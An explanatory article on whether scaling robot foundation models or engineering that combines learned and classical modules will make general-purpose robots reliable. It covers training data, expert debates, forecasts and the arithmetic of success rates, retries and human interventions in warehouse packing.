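# Scaling Robot Foundation Models or Engineering Integration: How Close General-Purpose Robots Are to Reliable Work

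## The dispute and the two routes

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical jobs, in places not arranged for it, without an engineer programming each job. Factories have used robots for decades, but most of them repeat one movement on nearly identical parts. Since 2023, a great deal of research and money has gone into a different kind of controller, a large neural network trained on recordings of physical work, much as chatbots are trained on text. Some roboticists expect that more recordings, larger networks and more computing power will make these controllers dependable. Others expect dependable robots to come from careful engineering that combines learned software with older, hand-written software. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a dispatch from the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, describes a field that is still far from building dependable general-purpose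 robots and divided over how to do it.

A robot arm that packs mixed orders in a warehouse might handle a bottle of shampoo, a bag of crisps and a boxed phone charger for one order, then two paperbacks and a soft toy for the next. It has to find each item in a bin, pick it up and place it in a carton without crushing what is already there, all day. Roboticists sometimes call this variational automation, because the robot and its workspace stay the same while the items vary. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, notes that such jobs are common in warehouses, factories and food processing and remain expensive to automate.

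A rollout is one attempt at a task, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that finish the task under stated conditions. An intervention is any moment when a person must help, reset or take over from the robot. Warehouses track units per hour (UPH), the number of items correctly handled in an hour, and mean time between failures or assists (MTBF/A), the average running time before something goes wrong or somebody steps in. If the arm attempts 300 items an hour and fumbles one in a hundred, its success rate is 99 percent and its UPH is at most 297, but a worker has to walk over every twenty minutes on average. About three in four videos of thirty consecutive picks would still show no mistakes.

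### Programs made of modules

The classical way to program the packing arm is to divide the work among separate software modules that pass their results along. A perception module takes images from depth cameras, groups the points in them into objects, and estimates each object's position and orientation. A planning module chooses where to grip the shampoo bottle, calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper there (inverse kinematics), and searches for a path that avoids the bin wall and the other items. A control module then compares each joint's measured angle with the planned one many times a second and adjusts the motors to reduce the difference. Engineers tune the interfaces between these modules by hand. Shinde (2026), in *Vision-language-action models are the next leap in autonomous robotics*, argues that this approach handles changing environments and flexible instructions poorly.

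Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, calls this body of methods good old-fashioned engineering. Its appeal, according to *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), is that engineers can test, repair or replace one module without touching the rest. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *Combining cultures, from code to canvas*, Goldberg also points out that a geometric method which works in one part of the workspace works in another after a change of coordinates, with no new data. The drawback is that engineers must assemble perception, grasping, motion planning and recovery again for each new application. Some objects are also hard to model, such as a bag of crisps, which changes shape in the gripper and has no simple geometric model.

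### Networks that output movements

In robotics, a policy is anything that maps a robot's inputs to its actions. A robot foundation model is a large neural network policy that is pretrained on varied data and then adapted to many robots and tasks. Two families of these models matter most.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the first. Its makers took a model already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further to write robot movements as if they were text. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares its effect on the field to that of GPT-3 on language modelling. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a VLA as a policy that turns what the robot observes at one moment into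 a whole series of movements. In simplified notation,

$$(I, \ell, q) \;\xrightarrow{\;\pi\;}\; (a_1, a_2, \dots, a_H)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $I$ the camera images, $\ell$ the instruction, $q$ the robot's own joint positions, and $a_1$ to $a_H$ a chunk of $H$ movements in a row. Predicting a chunk at once keeps small errors from compounding at every step, and it buys time, because large networks are slow. The 55-billion-parameter RT-2 produced movements only one to three times a second. Newer VLAs such as π0, from the startup Physical Intelligence, have about 3 billion parameters and a separate part that starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a smooth sequence of movements. π0 computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds on one graphics card and can control a robot at up to 50 movements a second.

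A world-action model (WAM), usually built from a model that generates video, is trained to predict both how the scene will change on video and which movements to make. Kadam and Parsa relay the argument that a VLA learns about physics only from robot actions, whereas a video model has already learned how scenes change over time, though it is weaker at following and reasoning about language. In the simplest design, the video model generates a short clip of the shampoo moving into the carton, and a second network, an inverse dynamics model, infers the movements that would turn each frame into the next. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) lists three alternatives: feeding the video model's internal features to the part that chooses movements, without finishing the clip; generating video and movements together in one network; and using video prediction only as an extra training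 task. DreamZero, a WAM with 14 billion parameters, generates video and movements together about seven times a second. After each chunk, it replaces its predicted frames with real camera images so that errors do not accumulate. The boundary between the two families is already blurring, since π0.7, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, uses a small world model to generate pictures of the next subgoal.

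### Where the training data come from

Robots have no equivalent of the web's text, so companies have to record their own training data. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely, either to do a job or to record demonstrations for training. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) explains that the network receives the images and joint positions from one moment of a demonstration and predicts the next movements. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to shrink the difference between its prediction and what the person did. This difference is the offline prediction error, which researchers can measure without running a robot.

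Teleoperated recordings fit the robot exactly because they come from the same machine, but they are expensive. Each hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, the operator often feels nothing through the controls, and according to Potter, only a fraction of the recordings prove useful.

Handheld-gripper data can be collected without a robot. People do tasks using a gripper fitted with sensors, which records movements that a robot with the same gripper could copy. According to The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?*, the startup Generalist AI has sent thousands of these grippers to people around the world and is aiming for 500,000 hours of data. Quality is a problem here too. ChinaTalk's reporters tried folding laundry with grippers and found it awkward and hard on the wrists. A Chinese company that pays people about $12 per usable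 hour rejects much of what they send in.

First-person human video comes from a camera worn by a person doing manual work. It requires the least effort from the worker, but it also contains the least information about how a robot moves, because no robot appears in the recorded work. Developers must either estimate the hand's motion from the video or train only on how the scene changes. A WAM can use this footage more directly than a VLA because it learns partly by predicting video. VLA developers use it too, and NVIDIA used 20,000 hours of it to train GR00T N1.7, an open model for humanoid robots.

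Developers use these sources in two stages. Pretraining is broad training on varied data, which for π0 meant on the order of 10,000 hours of robot recordings. Post-training is further training on a particular robot or task, often with a few dozen or a few hundred new demonstrations and increasingly with the robot's own attempts. In one method, RECAP, a second network estimates how much better or worse than expected each movement turned out. The policy then trains on demonstrations, autonomous attempts and human corrections labeled with those estimates. If a pretrained model does a task after no examples, researchers call the result zero-shot. They call it one-shot after one example and few-shot after a few.

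### Three meanings of integration

Integration means joining separately developed parts into one working system. People in the dispute use the word for at least three things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Goldberg's engineering route mostly combines learned components with classical geometry and control. In the packing cell, a neural network might choose where to grip the crisps, while inverse kinematics and a motion planner bring the arm there. He says Ambi Robotics, the parcel-sorting company he co-founded, works this way, and that he has been told the robot-taxi company Waymo does too. In a recent variant, software agents combine the components. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that control a robot by writing programs for it, and presents this approach as a complement to VLAs, which need large amounts of data. In a related system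 that Lorica describes, agents connect modules into a program, test it in simulation, and change whichever module fails.

Other researchers mean a planner or checking layer around one learned model. A large model breaks "pack this order" into steps such as "pick up the shampoo" and "put it in the carton", passes each step to a VLA, and checks the camera image to see whether the step worked. Kadam and Parsa write this as the product of two policies, a high-level one that picks a subtask from the image history and the instruction, and a low-level one that turns the subtask into movements. In MemER, one such system, the upper level runs about once a second and also stores key images, so the robot can act on something that happened minutes earlier. Every part of this arrangement can be learned, so someone who believes wholly in scaling can accept it. Both a planner over a VLA and a mix of learned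 and classical modules are combined systems, because each is a controller with several parts.

Both routes also require site engineering. Someone has to choose between suction cups and fingers, build a fixture that holds the carton open, write a recovery routine for two items stuck together, and decide who gets the call when the arm stops and what happens to the order meanwhile. One roboticist's guess, given to ChinaTalk, is that a finished general robot brain would be only about 20 percent of the way to any real impact. When a warehouse robot succeeds or fails because of its gripper, the result is not evidence for or against either classical planning or scaling.

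### The debate of May 2025 and the positions around it

The best-known exchange on the subject took place in Atlanta in May 2025, at the close of the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA). Six roboticists debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation", with Goldberg as moderator. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a write-up, *Data will solve robotics and automation*, in *Science Robotics* that August. Grassmann (2025) explains in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that each speaker gave a three-minute pitch for an assigned side, then moved towards a personal view during questions and closing remarks, and that all six had some sympathy for hybrid approaches. The speeches are therefore better evidence of what the good arguments are than of how many experts believe them.

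Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, argued for learning from data. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports her view that physics gives clean models of controlled settings but that these models break down elsewhere. She held that first principles cannot capture folding laundry or working safely beside a person on an assembly line. Her laboratory records volunteers cooking while sensors track their joints, gaze and fingertip pressure. By Grassmann's account, however, she also thought the transformer networks behind chatbots were a poor fit for robots and preferred designs that need less data, so her argument does not support making today's VLAs bigger.

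Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, came closer to that. He showed a two-armed robot that cored and sliced apples of different sizes and firmness. He said that as training demonstrations accumulated across many tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that programmers previously had to code by hand. This would matter a great deal for the packing arm, where recovery is a large part of the job. His evidence, though, was a series of impressive demonstrations, and he said himself that watching enough of them is what makes a person start to believe in data.

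Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for models and first principles. "Data can show us patterns, but models give us understanding," Kaelbling said, and she warned of systems that work until they suddenly fail. She also described intelligence as a mixture of data and prior knowledge, which makes the dispute one about how much of each to use. Billard argued that robot data are scarce and tasks endlessly varied, and that another recording helps only if it contains something new. Park objected to the energy and computing that the data-driven approach requires. He also warned that a network that handles more than 99 percent of situations can still cause a disaster in the rest, as self-driving cars have shown.

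Reports differ on the position of Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech. Grassmann lists him on the data side, arguing that complex tasks need a long empirical phase before anyone can model them. MIT CSAIL reports that he favoured a mixture, citing robots that had learned from raw data alone and stumbled in unusual situations that a model with some physics built in could have predicted. The assigned sides probably explain the difference. Tedrake also concluded that the field will probably need both, and that it is unsettled which should lead and when.

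Goldberg accepts the "Bitter Lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that large learned systems end up beating carefully analysed ones, and expects general-purpose robots to come from learning eventually. But he estimates the shortfall in robot data at 100,000 years of human reading and viewing, and thinks that combined systems can do useful work much sooner. Their work would then feed a data flywheel, in which working robots record data that improves them and opens up further jobs. He has a commercial interest in this approach through Ambi.

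Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, told Understanding AI for *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* that the same loop has a chicken-and-egg problem, since a robot must already be somewhat useful before its work can supply data. Goldberg would get past this with engineering, while Pathak puts much of his hope in training across a very wide range of simulated environments and robot bodies.

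The roboticist Chris Paxton used to favour planning and modular methods but has since changed his mind. In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, he predicts that data will eventually solve robotics and that future systems will still have modules, but that these will be trained end to end, so that training on errors in the final movement adjusts all of them together. On this view, a VLA is already modular, with one part for images and language and another for movements, and the kinds of data available, rather than an engineer's plan, will determine how the parts are divided. Paxton and Goldberg therefore agree about where robotics will end up but disagree about whether hand-written geometry is worth building into robots in the meantime.

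A result from late 2026 doesn't fit neatly with either view. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, succeeded in 64.9 percent of attempts on RoboDojo, a benchmark for controlling two robot arms, well ahead of many specialist robot models. That success rate would be too low to be useful for the packing arm, but if the result carries over to real jobs, scaling might succeed with far less robot data than either man assumes.

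### What the evidence has to settle

One question is whether robot performance rises predictably with scale. In language modelling it did, and researchers summarised the rise in scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to data, model size or computing power. The usual form is a power law, $E = aD^{-b}$, where $E$ is the error, $D$ is the amount of data, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to experiments. With $b = 0.3$, ten times the data halves the error. In robotics, the error that is easy to measure is the offline prediction error, the average gap between the model's predicted movements and the recorded ones. A model can reduce this error and still drop objects just as often, so only rollouts on a robot can show whether it has become more reliable.

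How reliable a robot must be to be useful also matters. Goldberg describes throughput as a combination of success rate and cycle time, and each further gain in either is harder to achieve. A controller with a 95 percent success rate may be close to being a product or far from it, depending on what an intervention costs and how fast a person would do the same work.

The last question is which route will reach the required reliability first, and for how many jobs. A combined system might pack orders reliably next year but need months of engineering for the next kind of job. A foundation model might take much longer to become as reliable, but then learn hundreds of jobs from a few demonstrations each. Someone who runs one warehouse and someone who hopes for a robot in every home could therefore back different routes based on the same results.

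## Arguments and forecasts about data

### The bitter lesson

Confidence in scaling comes largely from the history of other fields of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern that has repeated over seventy years. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at once, but progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold the program back. A more general method that uses far more computing power eventually produces the breakthrough. In chess, programs modelled on human understanding of the game lost out to massive search, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical models displaced methods based on phonemes and the vocal tract, and neural networks later went further in the same direction.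 Sutton attributes the pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computing power, which favours methods that can use more of it. He names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit.

In robotics, the built-in knowledge would be the geometry and physics in grasp and motion planners. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will Scaling Solve Robotics?*, an account of the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning, the most common argument for scaling there was that it had already worked for images and language. But *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), a summary of the magazine's October article, cites AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that what succeeded for language does not work for robots. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid warehouse robots, calls the premise that more data is the answer fundamentally flawed.

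Sutton gives no timetable, and he accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. Someone who has to automate a warehouse next year can therefore accept his argument and still use a motion planner. His argument is also about computing power, whereas robots mainly lack data. A computer that knows the rules of Go can turn more computing power into more experience by playing itself millions of times, but no such rules exist for a bag of crisps in a gripper. The lesson therefore applies to handling objects only if developers can turn computing power into realistic experience or pay people to provide enough of it.

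The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, replied to Sutton within a week. He returned to the dispute in September 2025 with *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, arguing that the famous successes of machine learning all relied on engineering that came before the learning. Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks use convolution, which applies the same learned filter everywhere in a picture. Language models receive text already divided into tokens, words or fragments of words.

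This rebuttal is only partly convincing, because Sutton explicitly allows for convolution, and tokens are learned from text. Brooks's stronger point is that people had spent a century or more learning to capture, store and transmit sound, images and writing before anyone trained a network on them, but they have no comparable technology for touch.

### Simulation

Simulation can turn computing power into experience for robots, and it already works for walking. Developers train a simulated robot on randomly varied stairs, bumps and other ground, a technique called domain randomisation, and then copy the trained controller to a real robot. Tedrake says in Automated's *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026) that a handful of variations is enough for a robot to walk over almost anything, and that this was easier than researchers had expected. One reason is that "the floor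 doesn't do anything," as the startup founder Brian Machado says in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026).

A crisp packet slides, bends and crumples as a robot's fingers close on it. Its motion depends on the exact points of contact, tiny deformations of the material, and friction that varies with microscopic features of the surface. Goldberg argues that engineers can neither measure these things well nor model them accurately, so a simulation can look perfect and still be physically wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Policies trained in simulation often work there but fail on real objects.

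Acrobatic robots can perform a rehearsed routine well but falter when they meet a kerb or a small child, a weakness that Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes training robots inside world models, which generate varied scenes, as one remedy. The self-driving companies Wayve and Waymo already do this. World models may stretch a given amount of real data a long way, but they struggle with situations outside their own training data, so developers still need to record the real world.

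### Video and touch

Video is the other large source. By Goldberg's count, YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, much of it showing people cooking, stacking and folding. It is difficult to recover the precise three-dimensional motion of fingers and objects from flat images. Software can track hands approximately, but its errors are large enough to matter for gripping. Goldberg does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

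Brooks has a more basic objection, which better tracking would not resolve. In 2025, the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla both announced that they would train their robots from video of people working, and Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data because video does not record touch. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, though she can still see and can feel forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip.

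Benjie Holson, then a colleague of Brooks at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, held a similar view. In September 2025 he published a test of fifteen household tasks, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange, which he thought would require more than vision and simple grippers. Within three and a half months, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them with robots that had no force sensing. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

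According to Understanding AI, the robots still succeeded only 52 percent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. The woman with numb fingertips also eventually lit her match. Together, these results suggest that touch affects how quickly and reliably a task gets done more than whether it can be done. Touch would therefore still matter to the owner of a packing arm, who is paying for speed and reliability.

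### Rare situations

Data also have to cover rare events. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut on 20 December 2025 that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robot taxis normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. That day they passed more than 7,000 dark signals, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights and had coped with smaller outages, but it had not prepared for so many dark lights at once.

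Ordinary recording captures rare mishaps slowly. If a certain kind of mishap occurs once in 10,000 hours in a packing cell, a dataset of 10,000 hours will contain about one example, and a dataset of a million hours will contain about a hundred. Developers can stage some mishaps, but only the ones they have thought of.

### The 100,000-year estimate

Goldberg's figure for the shortage of robot data has become a common reference point in the debate. He takes it from a November 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, and gives the result without the working. Round numbers reproduce it. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, and an adult reads about 240 words a minute, so reading all of it without a break would take

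$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{240} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{10}\ \text{minutes} \approx 89{,}000\ \text{years}.$$

Goldberg's 100,000-year estimate covers images as well as text in his essay, but only reading time in his interview for The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). The difference hardly matters for an estimate this rough.

He compares this with the largest robot dataset reported by mid-2025, which held about one year of recordings. Many robots working in parallel had produced it in under a year. He concludes that at that rate, a robot version of ChatGPT's training set would take 100,000 years to collect.

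The rate has changed. The table converts the hours in later datasets to years of continuous recording by dividing them by 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's essay, 2025 | about 8,800 | 1 |
| Robot teleoperation used for NVIDIA's GR00T 2 | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| Package sorting by Ambi's robots over four years | about 193,000 | 22 |
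| Generalist AI's GEN-0 model | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist AI's target | 500,000 | 57 |
| Million-hour collections of 2026 | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Goldberg's estimate for language and image models | about 876 million | 100,000 |

The largest collections have grown roughly a hundredfold since Goldberg wrote, and they would have to grow nearly 900-fold more to close the gap he described. But most of that growth is first-person human video and handheld-gripper data. Goldberg was counting video paired with robot motor commands, and the teleoperated part of GR00T 2's data still totals less than three years. Whether his gap has narrowed a great deal or very little depends on whether one accepts human recordings as a substitute.

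Money is probably not the obstacle to collecting human recordings. At the roughly $12 that one Chinese company pays for a usable hour, 876 million hours would cost about $10.5 billion and take about 440,000 people a year of full-time work. *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026) reports that the startup Skild raised $1.4 billion in a single round, enough to buy more than a tenth of those hours. Teleoperation costs more. Brooks notes that university laboratories already can't afford to pay people to generate data.

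### Hours, robot commands or variety

Hours and bytes are both poor units for comparing text with robot recordings, because successive video frames are nearly identical, whereas most sentences add information. Measured in bytes, robots were ahead of language models in 2025. According to Understanding AI, a robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte a day, or 365 terabytes a year. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up only about 60 terabytes.

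The target may also be too high, though Goldberg thinks physical skill is more complex than language and will need more data. Tedrake thinks people are framing the problem wrongly, because developers start from video and language models that already contain a lot of knowledge about the world. If so, robot data only have to supply what the web lacks, mainly the link between a movement and its physical result. Nobody has shown how many hours that takes. Tedrake's argument is a reason to think less than 100,000 years of data might be enough, but not that 100 years would be.

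Robot commands are not enough either. Ambi's 22 years of data include plenty of them, and Goldberg says the data have helped the company move from sorting packages to stacking them. But the data have not produced a robot that can cook, because they all come from moving packages. YouTube has 35,000 years of highly varied activity but no commands or forces. General-purpose learning seems to need recordings that span many tasks, objects and places and also capture touch and the robot's movements.

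The San Francisco startup Asimov, which runs a cleaning service whose cleaners wear sensors, evidently values data from a new home more than data from one it has already recorded. Hindustan Times reports that a customer's first three-hour clean is free, while later visits start at $10 an hour. Chris Paxton similarly argues in It Can Think that scaling will require data far more diverse than anything a laboratory can record, and that finding and selecting the right data will also be hard work. Goldberg agrees that variety is needed, and his data flywheel would have to supply it. A fleet of 10,000 robots running continuously would need ten years to record 100,000 years of data, and if the whole fleet did one job, most of that data would be repetitive.

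### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts of when robots will be useful range from under two years to several decades. The table below also includes self-driving forecasts, collected by Understanding AI, as a useful precedent. *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* covers the forecasts by Huang, Musk and Hurst. The rest come from Hindustan Times, The Robot Report and Brooks's essay on dexterity.

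| Who and when | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Missed; Waymo runs robot taxis in 11 cities |
| Ford, 2016 | Mass production of a car with no steering wheel by 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Missed |
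| Jensen Huang, NVIDIA, January 2026 | Humanoids match human ability in 2026 | In October, Agility's deployed humanoids did only simple jobs, such as moving bins |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, January 2026 | Optimus humanoid on public sale by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Alex Gajewski, Pantograph, 2026 | A robot that can assemble copies of itself in under two years | Open |
| Ken Goldberg, September 2025 | No humanoid surgeons or butlers within ten years | Open |
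| Rodney Brooks, September 2025 | More than ten years to the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity | Open |
| Jonathan Hurst, October 2026 | Ten years before robots do useful work in homes | Open |

Self-driving cars are a useful precedent because they did eventually work. Forecasters in 2015 and 2016 had seen real demonstrations and were right about the direction, but they underestimated rare situations, legal resistance and the work of running a fleet. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins have written that learned robot manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015. Robots have one advantage over cars, because a dropped parcel is much less likely to kill someone than a driving error.

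Companies also need their forecasts to attract investors. Skild's funding round valued it at $14 billion on $30 million of disclosed revenue, a price that depends on predicted growth. According to Dotan, Tesla had already delayed Optimus's release before Musk gave his latest date. The Uncanny Squad's newsletter *Four key takeaways from podcast* also reports that Tesla fell well short of a target of 5,000 Optimus robots in one year. Some forecasts are implausible given how few humanoids are now shipped. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10 percent of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. That is nearly 900 times the roughly 15,000 humanoids that all manufacturers shipped worldwide in 2025.

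Caution from people who sell humanoids deserves more weight because it goes against their commercial interest. Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that one founder after another played down expectations at an industry summit in California. Nicolaus Radford of Persona AI, which is developing a welding robot for a shipbuilder, said that help in the home was far beyond current machines. Hurst's ten-year estimate for homes deserves the same weight, since his company makes humanoids.

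Brooks is unusual among the sceptics in tracking how his forecasts turn out. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every year since. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up pretty well and had been, if anything, slightly too optimistic. The record is less impressive because most of his robotics predictions state only that something will not happen before a given year, so a technology that arrives thirty years late confirms them as well as one that arrives on time. He also grades the predictions himself. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he settled seven before their dates had passed, six of them as correct. He conceded that the seventh, that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026, was too optimistic. Brooks also has a commercial stake, as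 Robust.AI's wheeled warehouse robots compete with humanoids for investment.

He expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. He also predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home would go on sale no earlier than 2030 as an expensive product and no earlier than 2035 as an affordable one. He now thinks those two dates may be too early, because he has seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot getting around a realistically cluttered home.

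Brooks generally attributes failed forecasts to people confusing processes that run at different speeds. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* allows ten to twenty years for an idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration, another twenty or more for wide deployment and over fifty to reshape an economy. Brooks saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo had permission for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. One reader objected that such cycles are getting shorter, which Brooks dismissed as wishful thinking. But he admits in his own scorecard that he did not foresee SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38 percent a year for eight years. This partial counterexample shows that complex hardware can spread faster than he expects once it works.

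None of these forecasts comes from a systematic survey of roboticists, and they cover different things. Hurst is talking about homes, Huang about human-level ability and Brooks about profit. All three could be consistent with thousands of robots packing boxes in 2028. A date alone also does not support either route, since slow progress in robotics could equally result from too little data or too little engineering. Tedrake, who has founded a robotics startup, gives no date in his 2026 interview. He says that scaling has not yet reached its limits and that the field might still hit a wall.

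Forecasts are more informative when they name a task and explain why it is hard, as Holson's did. The field learned something about vision from his mistake. In January 2026 he published a harder list of tasks, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

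## How reliable a useful robot has to be

People who forecast useful robots rarely say how often a robot can fail and still be useful. A 95 percent success rate is nearly enough for some jobs, but in others a robot that fails one time in twenty would save almost no labour. Simple arithmetic can distinguish the two kinds of job for any published success rate.

### Jobs with many steps

To pack a bottle of shampoo, the arm must find it, grip it, lift it clear, carry it and put it down. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened in the steps before, and one failed step ruins the job. A job with $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

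$$P = p^n.$$

A robot that completes each step 99 percent of the time will finish a ten-step job about 90 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will finish about 60 percent of the time. To finish 99 times in 100, it needs to complete each step about 99.9 percent of the time.

Robots can do worse than the formula predicts. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA that completed 80 percent of short tasks in RoboCasa365, a simulated household benchmark. They then had a planner combine those skills into 20 longer jobs of 2 to 15 steps and ran each job five times. The formula predicts an average success rate of 41 percent, but the robot achieved 19 percent, even though the planner could repeat a failed step. Nearly half of the 81 failures came from bad planning or from the robot stopping where its arm could not do the next step properly, problems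 that seldom arise when a robot does one short task at a time. Without changing the VLA, the researchers added fixes for particular failures, such as a check that the target was within reach, and success rose to 47 percent.

### Noticing a failure and trying again

The formula can also underestimate the success rate, because a robot that drops the shampoo back into the bin can pick it up again. If the robot always notices a failure and each attempt is independent, a step with $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Allowing one retry per step raises each step's success rate from 95 to 99.75 percent, and the ten-step job's from 60 to about 97.5 percent.

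Retries help less with a step the robot is bad at. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) gives the example of a robot that had to insert two strawberries and succeeded in only 30 percent of attempts.

Three attempts raise that step's success rate to 66 percent, which leaves the whole job at about 34 percent. With six strawberries, the success rate for the whole job would fall to about 6 percent. Even six attempts per strawberry raise the step's success rate to only 88 percent.

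Robots also have to notice that a step has failed. A computer program reports an error when a command fails, but no such signal tells a robot that its gripper has closed on air. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, extend the formula to a checker that judges each attempt correctly with probability $\alpha$. The robot tries again whenever the checker reports a failure, which happens with probability

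$$r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha,$$

because the checker sometimes rejects a good attempt as well as catching bad ones. Within $k$ attempts, the step ends in a real success that the checker recognises with probability

$$p^* = p\alpha\,(1 + r + \dots + r^{k-1}) = p\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}.$$

The checker is a vision-language model that compares camera images with a description of the desired result. It was right at about 93 percent of 90 test moments. With $p = 0.8$, the formula predicts that allowing up to five attempts per step raises the success rate of a five-step job from 33 percent to 91 percent. However often the robot tries, the checker's errors limit each step to a success rate of about 98 percent, so a ten-step job stays below about 83 percent.

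All of that checker's mistakes were false reports of success. These are worse than false reports of failure, which waste a few attempts, because they send the robot on to the next step with an empty gripper. The robot in *From Dialogue to Execution* therefore treats doubtful cases as failures.

Retries also help much less if the robot keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a bottle comes out of the bin only when the gripper approaches from the side, and the camera image after a failed attempt looks just like the one before it. If a policy with no memory and no randomness first approaches from above, it will do so every time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Remember What Changes the Odds* that if such a policy's first choice is right with probability $\rho$ at each of $N$ such steps, it can't finish more than $\rho^N$ of jobs, however many retries it gets. In their simplified simulation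 of a ten-step job, a policy succeeded 88 percent of the time when it kept records of its failures and 1.7 percent of the time when it didn't.

### What failures cost in human help

Suppose a packing station attempts 300 items an hour and each failure takes a person two minutes to fix. If the arm keeps working on other items during the fix, the person spends $300 \times (1-s) \times 2$ minutes an hour helping, where $s$ is the success rate. The last column of the table shows the output if the arm stops and waits instead.

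| Success rate | Failures per hour | Person's time per hour | Running time between failures | Correct items per hour if the arm carries on | Correct items per hour if the arm waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 270 | 135 |
| 95% | 15 | 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 285 | 190 |
| 99% | 3 | 6 minutes | 20 minutes | 297 | 270 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 36 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | 299.7 | 297 |

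At 90 percent reliability, the station needs a full-time attendant, so it saves no labour unless it works faster than the attendant could. At 99 percent, one person could look after several stations, and at 99.9 percent the time spent helping the robots hardly matters.

The fourth column shows the mean time between failures or assists (MTBF/A), and the last two show units per hour (UPH). Factories used such measures long before robot foundation models existed. *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment* (Weidman, 2009) describes mean time between failures and mean time between assists as standard measures of how often chip-making machines stop. An equipment standard from the industry body SEMI also defines mean cycles between failures and mean time to repair.

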